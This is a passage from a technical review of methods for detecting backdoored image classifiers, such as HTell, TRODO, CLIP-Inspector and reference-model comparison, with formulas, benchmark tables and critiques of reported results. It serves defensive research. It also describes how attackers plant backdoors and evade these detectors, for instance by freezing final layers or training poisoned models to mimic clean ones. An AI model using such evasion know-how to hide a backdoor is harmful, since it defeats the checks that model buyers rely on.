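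HTell first sends 32 random-noise images through the earlier layers to find the range of the features' values. If the values are never negative, it draws each number in a probe uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can be positive or negative, it usually draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the range. It then feeds a batch of these probes to the head and calculates the average probability of each class. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the attacker's target. For one network design, it uses the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities instead of the average.

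A short calculation shows what the test responds to when the head is a single layer. With uniform probes, the target class's score exceeds that of class j by an average of

½ · Σ_i (w_ti − w_ji) + (b_t − b_j),

and this lead varies from probe to probe with a standard deviation of |w_t − w_j|/√12. Suppose there are 512 features, the biases are equal, and the target's weights are larger than the other class's by 0.01 on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 0.05. The average lead is then 2.56, with a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the target beats the other class on practically every probe. A shift too small to notice in any single weight becomes obvious when it affects all of them, whether a backdoor or ordinary training caused it.

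With normal probes centred on zero and equal biases, no class can score highest more than half the time. The class that scores highest on one probe scores lowest on the same probe with all signs reversed, and both probes are equally likely. A backdoor therefore has to show up in other ways, such as very high probabilities on some of the probes. In practice, HTell detected 97% of backdoored EfficientNet models with normal probes but only 63% with uniform ones, while for ResNet-18 the uniform probes were better, at 99% against 81%.

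### Reading the weights directly

If larger weights reveal a backdoor's target class, a program can look for them without sending any probes. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) tests whether one class's average last-layer weight is an outlier. It reports 98% detection on a varied set of more than 650 models. When Yu, Yin and colleagues ran the method on their own models, it detected only 58% of the backdoored ones and flagged 16% of the clean ones. In a test with small patches as triggers, the method detected at least 97% of the backdoors in GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 but none in PreactResNet-18, a design for which HTell needs normal probes.

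In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) extend this approach with DFBScanner, the companion to HTell. It calculates up to 62 indicators from the last layer's weights and biases, such as their averages, lengths and spread. It combines them into a score for each class and compares the result with the average for clean models. DFBScanner looks for the same kind of bias but isn't a probe test, because it sends the network no input.

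| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models in the largest test | 4,850 | 4,320 |
| Detected | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Clean models in that test | 426 | 382 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Average time per model | 13 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Detected on CIFAR-10 when the attacker freezes the last part | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Detected on traffic signs when the attacker freezes the last part | 5.0% | 2.5% |

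DFBScanner's headline false-alarm rate of 0.95% comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models. Its detection rate also varied with the network's design. On CIFAR-10, it detected every backdoored ResNet-18 but only 66% of backdoored models with a small six-layer network.

When Yu and colleagues replaced HTell's average probabilities with the share of probes assigned to each class, it still detected 96.5% of backdoored models and flagged 4.9% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 alone, detection fell to 89%. These figures can't be carried over to images, because HTell's random features cover the head's input much more evenly than the features of real pictures would.

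Both tools also needed many other models for calibration. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. A buyer with a single model of an unusual design would have no such set. HTell works better when the buyer has many models of the same design, some of them possibly backdoored, because it can rank them by suspicion without a fixed threshold. In mixtures of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the average precision of this ranking was 91% to 100%, depending on the design and the mixture, where 100% means that every backdoored model ranked ahead of every clean one.

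Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, HTell would flag about 99 of them, along with 209 clean models, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The attacks in the HTell experiments all rely on a trigger that the attacker adds to a picture, so the results don't show how well HTell would detect a semantic backdoor. HTell also needed a different rule for two attacks that don't favour a single class. In one, the trigger moves each class to a neighbouring one, and in the other, the attacker leaves the training labels correct. For both, Yu and colleagues compared the whole pattern of average probabilities with that of clean models. This detected 99% of the backdoors that move every class and 98% of those with correct labels, but in the latter test it also flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

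### Hiding the backdoor in earlier layers

The low detection rates at the bottom of the table come from an adaptive attacker who trains a clean model, then freezes its last part and retrains only the earlier layers on poisoned data. An honest developer could have produced the same frozen part, so neither tool can detect anything abnormal in it. The tools flag these backdoored models not much more often than they falsely flag clean ones.

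The results in the two papers differ on how much this hurts the attacker. In the HTell experiments, accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point and the trigger worked about as well as before. In the DFBScanner experiments, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points and the trigger's success rate by 8 to 9 points.

Yu and colleagues recovered most of the detections by feeding HTell's random numbers into the network one block earlier, which raised its detection rate to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on traffic signs. They didn't test an attacker who freezes that block as well. Sending unfamiliar images through the whole network would at least run the layers that contain the backdoor, but neither paper tests whether the class counts would then reveal it.

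## Pushing unfamiliar images towards a known class

A backdoored model might spread unfamiliar pictures fairly evenly over its classes and still be unusually easy to push towards one class. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on this idea, called TRODO. The tester slightly changes each unfamiliar picture to make the model as confident as possible in some class, then measures how much its confidence rises. The tester takes a large average rise as a sign of a backdoor.

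TRODO uses the model's gradients to find the most effective change, so the tester needs white-box access. Someone who has bought or downloaded a model file has that access, but the lock company couldn't run the test through a lock that only returns a name.

### How TRODO scores a model

The tester first makes near-OOD images. In the main version of the method, the tester takes a few clean pictures of the kind the model was trained on and applies three harsh distortions to them in random order, such as elastic stretching, rotation, and cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere. The results keep much of the look of the training pictures but should no longer show a proper example of any class. A tester who has no clean pictures of that kind applies the same distortions to images from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection with 200 classes. Mirzaei and colleagues call this second version TRODO-Zero.

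The model's confidence in a picture x is its largest softmax probability:

m(x) = max_c p_c(x).

The tester then raises m in ten small steps:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇m(x_t)) ).

Here ∇m lists how fast the confidence grows as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, and α is the size of the step. If the total change exceeds a limit ε, Π shrinks it to ε. The search has no target class, so it moves towards whichever class is easiest to reach.

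If x_i* is the final version of picture x_i, the model's score is the average rise over n pictures:

S = (1/n) · Σ_i ( m(x_i*) − m(x_i) ).

Suppose three pictures start with confidences of 12%, 15% and 18% and end with 80%, 90% and 85%. The rises are 68, 75 and 67 percentage points, which average 70, so S is 0.70.

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a picture starts at 90%, its confidence can rise by at most 10 points. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that OOD pictures start near 1/K for a model with K classes, or 10% for ten classes. That fits Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs drift to a constant for some very unfamiliar images, but the networks in the leave-one-out experiments often gave high confidence to images from classes they had not been trained on. A model with a semantic backdoor that already labels many unfamiliar pictures "horse" with high confidence might even get a low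 score, because that confidence has little room to rise.

### Setting the limit and the threshold

The tester trains a clean model of the same design, called a surrogate, and uses it to set both ε and the threshold. The limit ε is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence on the probes to 50%. Mirzaei and colleagues chose 50% to represent the region near a decision boundary. Confidence can be no higher than 50% exactly on a boundary, because two classes tie there.

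For the threshold, the tester calculates the surrogate's rise S_i for each probe, converts it to −log(1 − S_i), and fits a normal distribution to the results. The threshold τ is the value that the largest of 50 draws from this distribution would stay below with 95% probability. Since 0.95^(1/50) is about 0.999, τ is roughly the 99.9th percentile. For a ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet, τ was 1.15, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.68. (The published pseudocode compares τ with the plain average S, which can never be more than 1, so the threshold presumably applies to the converted score.)

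The 95% describes how much the rise varies from picture to picture in one clean model. The tester can't use it to infer what share of clean models would exceed the threshold, because separately trained networks can respond quite differently to unfamiliar images, and the size of that difference can't be measured from a single surrogate. Mirzaei and colleagues also list as a limitation that every new architecture needs its own surrogate and settings.

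Anyone reproducing the test would also have to check what ε measures. For the ResNet-18 it was 0.048, which the paper describes as the length of the whole change. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length shifts each value by less than a quarter of a brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. If ε instead limits the change to each pixel, as is common with sign-based steps, it allows about 12 brightness steps.

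### The blind-spot hypothesis

Mirzaei and colleagues expect the scores of clean and backdoored models to differ. To learn a backdoor, a network has to fit the trigger very closely while still doing its normal job. They argue that this distorts the decision boundary and creates "blind spots", regions where the model treats OOD images as if they belonged to a known class. A small push should then be enough to move a nearby image into a blind spot, while the same push should have less effect in a clean model.

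The initial evidence for TRODO comes from an experiment with known triggers. Adding them to OOD images such as random noise sharply raised the backdoored model's confidence for all eight types of backdoor tested. So a trigger can work on images that look nothing like the training data, but the experiment doesn't show that a gradient search will find the trigger's effect. The search might instead find an ordinary adversarial change, which can fool clean networks too. The limit on the size of the change matters because TRODO relies on a difference in degree between backdoored and clean models, and with a large enough limit the search could make almost any model confident.

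The hypothesis is also meant to hold for models with adversarial training, which can hide the signs that other detectors look for. This training protects a network much less against small changes to unfamiliar images than against small changes to familiar ones. Mirzaei and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.74. When an attacker could alter the images slightly, the AUROC fell to 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

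### What the theorems prove

Mirzaei and colleagues support the hypothesis with two theorems about adversarial risk, the average amount by which the worst small change to an input can raise a function h. For changes of length up to α, where α is small, this is approximately

risk ≈ α · E|∇h(x)|,

or α times the average length of the gradient.

One theorem concerns unfamiliar inputs. It considers a distribution that matches the training data except that certain averages, the moments of order k, have shifted by an amount s. The risk is then at least

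α·|s|·C − α·|E∇h(x)|,

where C depends on the model and the expectation is over the training distribution. The guaranteed minimum grows in proportion to the shift. For a small shift the bound may be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. It applies to clean and backdoored models alike, so it can't explain a difference between them. Nor does it explain why near-OOD images should work better than far-OOD ones, since the bound keeps growing with distance.

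The theorem about backdoors assumes n clean training examples and m poisoned ones, all with the same trigger t and the same target. If the model is fitted by least squares and n is very large, its risk grows at least in proportion to

(m/n) · |t|.

More poison or a larger trigger therefore makes the model easier to push. But the proof covers only linear models and linear approximations of two-layer networks around their starting weights, and it assumes training data without noise. Mirzaei and colleagues tested ResNets and vision transformers, which are far deeper and aren't trained this way, so the theorem makes blind spots in those networks plausible but doesn't prove that they exist.

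The experiments show little evidence that risk grows in proportion to the share of poisoned training data. When that share increased from 1% to 10%, TRODO's average accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 90.7%, and it was highest at 5%. Accuracy isn't the same as risk, but if the risk had grown tenfold, one would expect the models with more poison to be much easier to detect.

### Results on the main benchmark

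Mirzaei and colleagues trained models on five datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, and the faces of public figures. Each test set had 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, with 20 for each of eight attacks. In half the test sets, every backdoor had a single target class, and in the other half, the target depended on the picture's true class. The table shows the percentage of ResNet-18 models that each method classified correctly, averaged over the datasets.

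| Method | One target, normal training | One target, adversarial training | Many targets, normal training | Many targets, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.0% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |

MM-BD looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusual margin, and FreeEagle does something similar with the network's internal features. Both rely on one class standing out, so they do badly when there are many targets. TRODO doesn't look for a particular class, and its accuracy falls by only about three points when there are many targets. Without clean data, it falls by 11 points. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, TRODO scored 82.8% and TRODO-Zero 73.7% on backdoors with one target.

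TRODO's accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was right about every model in the test for WaNet, an attack that warps the picture very slightly, but on digits it was right about only 68% of models in the test for an attack that gives each picture its own invisible trigger. None of the eight attacks was a semantic backdoor. Berta and colleagues compared their detector for semantic backdoors with several others but did not include TRODO.

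Some of the comparisons with rival methods are questionable. Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for a small patch that sends any picture to one class, scored 23.1% on backdoors with many targets. Half of the models were clean, so even if it missed every backdoor, it must have wrongly flagged at least 54% of the clean ones, although Mirzaei and colleagues had set it up for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They also put TRODO's lead on adversarially trained models at 24.8 points, but their table lists FreeEagle at 72.3%, which makes the lead 15 points.

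Outside tests by Yu and colleagues give some support to the ranking of the rival methods. MM-BD and FreeEagle were about equally good, and Neural Cleanse worked well against simple patches but failed against more complex triggers.

The 50% confidence level that determines ε also affects the main result. Mirzaei and colleagues tried seven levels from 20% to 80%. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 90.7% at their chosen level and between 81.6% and 86.4% at the others. Accuracy also changed unevenly between levels. On digits, for example, it was 81% at a level of 20%, 75% at 30% and 89% at 40%. A tester with a new kind of model and no labelled examples to tune on should probably expect accuracy below 90.7%.

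### Results on TrojAI

TrojAI is a harder test because other people built the models. The programme began in 2020 and proceeded in rounds, each with a new set of clean and backdoored models. Competing teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. Mirzaei and colleagues didn't take part in the competition, but they tested TRODO on the models released from all the image-classification rounds. The table compares TRODO with K-Arm, the most accurate of the older methods in most of these tests. Nearly half of the models had backdoors, so guessing would score about 50%.

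| Round | TRODO | K-Arm | Seconds per model, TRODO | Seconds per model, K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 152 | 262 |
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 194 | 284 |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 107 | 1,743 |
| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% | 122 | 1,634 |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 118 | 1,581 |
| 11 | 61.3% | no result | 984 | no result |

K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO in three of the five rounds where both have a result, but TRODO was always faster, usually more than ten times faster. On round 11, TRODO did only modestly better than guessing. MM-BD, the only other method with a result for that round, scored 51.3%.

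K-Arm reconstructs triggers. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class, and it treats the model as suspect if one class needs an unusually small pattern. To save time, it works on one class at a time and keeps returning to the ones whose patterns are shrinking fastest. A team within the programme developed it, which may have given it an advantage on these rounds. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models of a particular round.

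They conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models to learn from. But even in a clean model, reconstruction may find one of the natural trojans described earlier. TRODO probably shares this problem, because it also searches for inputs that push a model towards a class.

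Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, is meant to filter out natural triggers. It identifies the neurons that account for the normal difference between two classes, then those that a reconstructed trigger affects. If the two groups overlap heavily, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by between 17% and 41%. TRODO has no such check and relies only on its threshold.

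### Which images to start from

The choice of probes changes TRODO's accuracy considerably. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced Tiny ImageNet with three other datasets: STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST.

| Probe dataset | Digit models | CIFAR-10 models | Traffic-sign models | CIFAR-100 models | Face models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 70.9% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
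| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2% | 91.0% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| SVHN | 92.3% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.6% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 69.5% | 72.1% |

Switching the probe images from STL-10 to Fashion-MNIST lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 78.7% for CIFAR-10 models but raised it from 70.9% to 94.6% for digit models. No dataset was best for every model, and probes generally worked better when they resembled the training data. Mirzaei and colleagues measured this resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. The distance is only a rough guide to which probes work best, since STL-10 gave a better result than Tiny ImageNet even though Tiny ImageNet was slightly closer to CIFAR-10.

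Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so the best probes for CIFAR-10 models were mostly distorted pictures of objects from the models' training classes. This differs from the idea of testing a classifier with unfamiliar objects, and it suggests that a probe's closeness to the known classes matters more than whether it shows an unseen one.

Each dataset in the table supplied the probes and also determined ε and the threshold, so the differences between rows may partly reflect better or worse settings. The Tiny ImageNet row is also identical to the results of the version with clean training data, not those of TRODO-Zero, so it is unclear which images the test used in the other rows.

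The number of probes matters much less. TRODO-Zero normally uses about 1,000 images, and cutting that to about 100 lowered its average accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.3%.

### Attackers who know the method

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested TRODO against two adaptive attackers. For backdoors with one target, average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.3% against the first attacker and 87.1% against the second. For backdoors with many targets, it fell from 87.5% to 82.7% and 75.9%, respectively. The lowest result was 67.0%, on adversarially trained face models. The researchers suggest that the random distortions help the method because an attacker can't predict exactly which probes the tester will use.

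The people who designed TRODO also designed these attackers, and someone with more to gain might try harder. Researchers in TrojAI developed an attack called GRASP that got past gradient-based trigger searches without making the backdoor less effective. Nobody seems to have tested TRODO against GRASP, and there appears to be no independent retest of TRODO at all.

The review of backdoor defences by Abad and colleagues shows why such a retest would be useful. They count about 58% of papers as considering an adaptive attacker, which conflicts with their statement that researchers almost never test defences against one. TRODO also considers one. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet. TRODO's main benchmark is typical in having no ImageNet models.

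Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, not including TRODO, each on its default settings. Many defences that did well on small datasets failed on ImageNet. In a separate test of three detection methods, they poisoned ten models and checked how many each method found. The detectors caught simple patch triggers but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves all the training labels correct. Results also tended to be slightly better on ResNet-18, the network behind TRODO's headline figure, than on other designs.

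### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

TRODO's test sets were half backdoored, but real collections of models presumably contain far fewer backdoors. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, a the share of those that the test detects (its sensitivity), and b the share of clean models that it correctly passes (its specificity). The share of alarms that are right is

a·π / ( a·π + (1 − b)·(1 − π) ).

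If a and b are both 90.7% and 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, as in the HTell example, the test would detect 91 of the 100 and wrongly flag 921 of the 9,900 clean models, so only about 9% of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

Mirzaei and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the true values of a and b could be quite different. On a test set that is half clean, many combinations of a and b give 90.7% accuracy. The table shows four of them applied to the same 10,000 models.

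| Sensitivity | Specificity | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.4% | 100 | 1,841 | 5% |
| 90.7% | 90.7% | 91 | 921 | 9% |
| 82.4% | 99% | 82 | 99 | 45% |
| 81.4% | 100% | 81 | 0 | 100% |

When backdoors are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Someone who screens many models should set a higher threshold than someone who has reason to suspect a particular model, even if this means missing more backdoors.

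An alarm can be useful even when 91% of alarms are false. In the second row, an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 9%, and a pass lowers it to 0.1%. TRODO takes a few minutes per model, so it could narrow the 10,000 models to about 1,000 for a slower test, provided that the slower test doesn't produce the same errors.

### Looking for one change that works on every picture

TRODO finds a separate change for each picture, although most triggers have to work on many pictures. A stricter test would look for a single change that sends all the unfamiliar pictures to the same class. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by choosing the short text that matches it best, such as "a photo of a dog".

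A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by training a small extra network that adjusts the texts for each picture. The two large networks that process pictures and text don't need retraining. Jindal and colleagues consider a company that pays a supplier to train the small network. A dishonest supplier can put a backdoor in it and leave the large networks untouched, so checks on the image network find nothing wrong.

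Their test needs white-box access, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled OOD images. For each class c, it searches for one change δ to the pixels that minimises

L(δ) = −(1/n) · Σ_i [ s_c(x_i + δ) − max_{k≠c} s_k(x_i + δ) ],

where s_c is the match between the picture and the text for class c. No pixel value may change by more than 4 brightness steps out of 255. The bracket is the lead of class c over its strongest rival, so the search looks for a change that gives c the largest possible average lead. After 32 steps, the tester adds δ to a separate set of OOD images and counts how many the model assigns to c.

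The limit on brightness makes the count informative. Neural Cleanse has no such limit, and on one dataset it found a pattern that sent over 99% of pictures to the chosen class in both clean and backdoored models. The supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* reports that, with the limit, the best change for any class of the clean model worked on about 34% of pictures. In the backdoored models, the change for the target class worked on 73% to 99%.

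Each class then gets an anomaly score, which is high if its change works on many pictures and the search reached a low value of L. The test flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average for all classes. The experiments covered up to 50 classes per model, and with 50 normally distributed scores, at least one would exceed that threshold by chance about 68% of the time. The supplement also mentions discarding a score if the reconstructed trigger works on fewer than half of the pictures, which probably prevents most of these false alarms.

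Jindal and colleagues tested one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. The method detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models, identified the right target class in 37 of them, and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse and 0.69 for another trigger-reconstruction method. The errors occurred on datasets that were difficult to classify, such as images of different types of aircraft.

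The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because flagging every model would have scored 80%. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, which could plausibly be from below 1% to about 44%. If that rate were 10%, and 1% of models had a backdoor, only about 9% of alarms would be correct, the same as in the TRODO example.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the reconstructed triggers resemble the real ones. Jindal and colleagues retrained the backdoored models on correctly labelled pictures that carried the reconstructed trigger. On average, this reduced the share of pictures on which the attacker's own trigger worked from 84% to 6%. Retraining with random noise in place of the reconstructed trigger only reduced it to 53%, and retraining on clean pictures to 65%.

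OOD images were nearly as good for reconstructing triggers as images like those the model was trained on. For the attack designed specifically for CLIP, triggers reconstructed from OOD images worked 95.3% of the time on average, compared with 98.6% for those from familiar images. The number of images mattered more than it did for TRODO. With 100 OOD images instead of 1,000, the average success rate fell to 60%, and the rate on one dataset fell to 1%.

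Jindal and colleagues also built ten models to evade the method and report that it detected eight. The count should apparently be seven, because a reconstructed trigger must work on at least half of the pictures to count as a detection, and one of the eight worked on only 32%. Evading the method also weakened the attacker's own trigger, which worked on 64% of pictures instead of 99%.

They haven't tested the method on semantic backdoors, and a change of 4 brightness steps might not imitate a picture of fruit. The method detected backdoors in all three models where they had poisoned the image network instead of the small one, so it may also work on ordinary classifiers. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers differently, using an image generator guided by the suspect classifier to produce candidates. It was up to 7.1% more accurate than the alternatives on BackdoorBench, a standard collection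 of attacks.

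## Comparing a suspect model with freshly trained ones

TRODO sets its threshold using a single clean model, so it can't measure how much clean models differ. A tester who has the training data and knows the training recipe can train enough models to measure that variation. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority in this position, checking a supplier's model for a semantic backdoor.

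### Setting the threshold

The authority first trains 14 clean models the way the supplier should have trained its own, varying only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. It then trains 14 poisoned models, adding unrelated pictures to one randomly chosen class in each. The authority doesn't know what kind of picture would activate the supplier's backdoor, so its own backdoors are only stand-ins.

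To judge a suspect model, the authority measures its distance from each clean model and uses the median distance as the suspect model's score. Separately trained clean models never match exactly, but a poisoned model should be further from them than they are from each other. The authority uses poisoned models only to help set the threshold. If the clean models score between 0.10 and 0.14 and the poisoned ones between 0.18 and 0.30, any threshold between 0.14 and 0.18 separates the two groups, and the authority uses the midpoint, 0.16.

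If the groups overlap, the authority picks the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A test that flags 13 of the 14 poisoned models and passes 12 of the 14 clean ones has a J of 0.93 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.79. A perfect test scores 1. Flagging every model scores 0, as does guessing on average. A negative J means the test did worse than guessing. With 14 models in each group, every mistake lowers J by about 0.07.

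To evaluate the method, Berta and colleagues removed one of the 28 models at a time, set the threshold with the other 27, and classified the one they had removed.

### Measuring the distance between two models

The distance between two models depends on their answers to a fixed set of inputs. Berta and colleagues tried five ways of comparing the answers to one input, the simplest of which only checks whether the labels differ. The most reliable was the cosine distance between the two lists of class scores, taken before softmax turns them into probabilities:

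d = 1 − (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|).

Here z and z′ are the scores that the two models give to the same picture. If one model scores a photograph 2 for Anna, 1 for Ben and 0 for Carla, and the other scores it 1, 2 and 0, the dot product is 4 and each score vector has length √5, so the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The distance depends only on the proportions of the scores, not their overall size. If the second model's scores are 4, 2 and 0 instead, the distance is 0, even though that model gives Anna a probability of 87% and the first gives her 67%.

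Adding a constant to every score changes the cosine distance but not the softmax probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but the cosine distance between the two lists is 1.71. A tester who sees only probabilities can't tell these lists apart and would have to adjust the measure, for instance by first subtracting each list's average.

The authority also has to combine the distances for all the inputs into one number. The standard deviation worked better overall than the average, median or maximum. Suppose one model is at a distance of 0.1 from a clean model on each of four inputs, while another is at 0.4 on one input and 0 on the other three. Both average 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first model and about 0.2 for the second. One would expect the second pattern from a backdoor, which leaves most answers alone and changes a few drastically.

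### Five kinds of input

The inputs could be the training images, test images from the same classes, or random noise. They could also be adversarial images, which are test images altered to mislead the models being compared, or inverted images, which a program generates from the suspect model. The table shows J for each kind of input, using the cosine distance and the standard deviation. All the models are ResNet-18s. The dog-breed and face classifiers had ordinary training.

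| Inputs | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training | Dog breeds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
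| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

Test images worked well on the first two datasets, although they show only familiar classes and none of them activates the backdoor. Learning the extra pictures must therefore also have changed the model's scores for ordinary ones. With adversarial training, test images separated the clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 models perfectly, so Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model. The supplier has little reason to object, since the customer chooses the training method.

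They have no formal explanation for the improvement. Adversarial training might make separately trained clean models more alike, so that a poisoned one stands out more. But for CIFAR-10, they also trained the adversarially trained models on a million extra computer-generated images, which could explain some of the improvement. They didn't add images for Imagenette, where J with test images also rose from 0.86 to 1.00. It fell back to 0.86, though, when they made the adversarial training stronger.

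Random noise did reasonably well on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and badly on most others. This may be because smooth networks give nearly all random images almost the same output, as Somepalli and colleagues showed. A thousand random images would then provide little more information than one, and the distances would hardly vary from image to image. The effect should be stronger for larger images and for networks that adversarial training has made smoother, which fits the pattern in the table.

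On faces, the test classified only 8 of the 28 models correctly when it used random noise. That is too few to be likely by chance, but it doesn't mean the authority should reverse the verdicts. If the scores contain no information, removing a model with a high score from its group can shift the threshold so that the test misclassifies that model.

Face classification is the task closest to the door lock example, and the method worked less well on it than on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. With test images, it classified 21 of 28 face models correctly. With training images, it classified 24 correctly, although training images were among the weaker choices elsewhere. The lock company can't avoid faces if it wants to check the classifier it has bought, whereas an authority that picks its own task can.

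The design of the network mattered less. On CIFAR-10, test images gave a J of 1.00 for a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Random noise gave 0.36 for all three. Poisoning all ten classes at once defeats detectors that look for one unusual class, but here it made the models easier to detect, and every kind of input except noise gave a J of 1.00.

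Detectors designed to find added triggers did much worse. K-Arm had a J of 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and about 0 on adversarially trained ones, probably because it searches for a small trigger and a semantic backdoor has none.

### The missing test of unseen classes

None of the five sets consists of natural pictures from unseen classes, such as photographs of strangers or teapots. Berta and colleagues used such pictures to count how often classifiers assigned them to each class, but did not measure distances with them, so how well they would work in this test has not been measured.

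Either result is plausible. A poisoned model often assigns many kinds of unfamiliar pictures to the poisoned class, which should increase its distance from the clean models. But clean models also disagree more about unusual pictures than about ordinary ones, so the distances between them would probably grow too. The result depends on which distance grows more. Anyone who has already trained the 28 models need only run them on another set of pictures to find out.

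### Generating inputs from the suspect model

The authority can use inverted images to look for the unknown content that activates a backdoor. If a classifier has learned to label fruit "horse", there must be pictures that it confidently labels "horse" although they look nothing like the horses in its training data. The authority can search for these pictures without knowing that fruit is involved, but it needs white-box access to the suspect model.

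The search starts from a training picture of a horse, whose features in the suspect model are h. It looks for a different list of features, ĥ, that minimises

0.1 · cos(h, ĥ) − p_horse(ĥ),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists and p_horse is the probability of "horse" that the last layer computes from ĥ. Features with a similarity of 0.9 and a probability of 99% get a value of −0.90. Features with a similarity of 0.1 and a probability of 97% get −0.96, so the search prefers them. It gives up a little confidence to get much further from the real horse.

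The authority then runs a second search for a picture that produces these features. The search adjusts the weights of a small image-generating network rather than the pixels, which makes the result look more like a natural picture. The authority makes ten images per class and keeps only those for which the suspect model gives the intended class a probability of at least 50%.

For a CIFAR-10 model with the fruit backdoor, the search produced fruit-like images that the model labelled "horse". Clean models would not be expected to do the same, so the distance on these images is large. But inverted images had no overall advantage over test images in the table, and they were nearly useless for faces. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may be the cause, but they leave this open.

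### Suppliers who know the method

The reason to use inverted images is that a supplier may expect the test and train a poisoned model to pass it. Berta and colleagues trained poisoned models to match a clean model's scores on the normal training data. Such a model looks clean on ordinary pictures, but it can't match the clean model on fruit without losing the backdoor. Inverted images target the inputs where the two models must still differ.

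In the most realistic test, the authority had 90 clean and 90 poisoned Imagenette models for calibration, and some of the poisoned ones imitated clean models. It then classified 25 other clean models and 25 other poisoned ones, 15 of which were imitators. Inverted images gave a J of 0.72 (43 correct verdicts out of 50), and test images gave 0.48 (37 correct). With only 28 calibration models, the average J was 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images.

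The search for inverted images also worked better than simpler versions. Leaving out the image-generating network or merging the two steps lowered J at almost every strength of imitation. But the detector's designers also designed the imitation, and they say a better attack may exist.

### Learning the probes from many models

Another way to use reference models is to let a program learn both the probes and the rule for interpreting the answers. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained between 1,000 and 2,000 small classifiers for each dataset and network design, half of them with backdoors. They then adjusted a few images z_1 to z_M, together with a simple classifier h, to minimise the total error

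Σ_n loss( h( f_n(z_1), …, f_n(z_M) ), c_n ).

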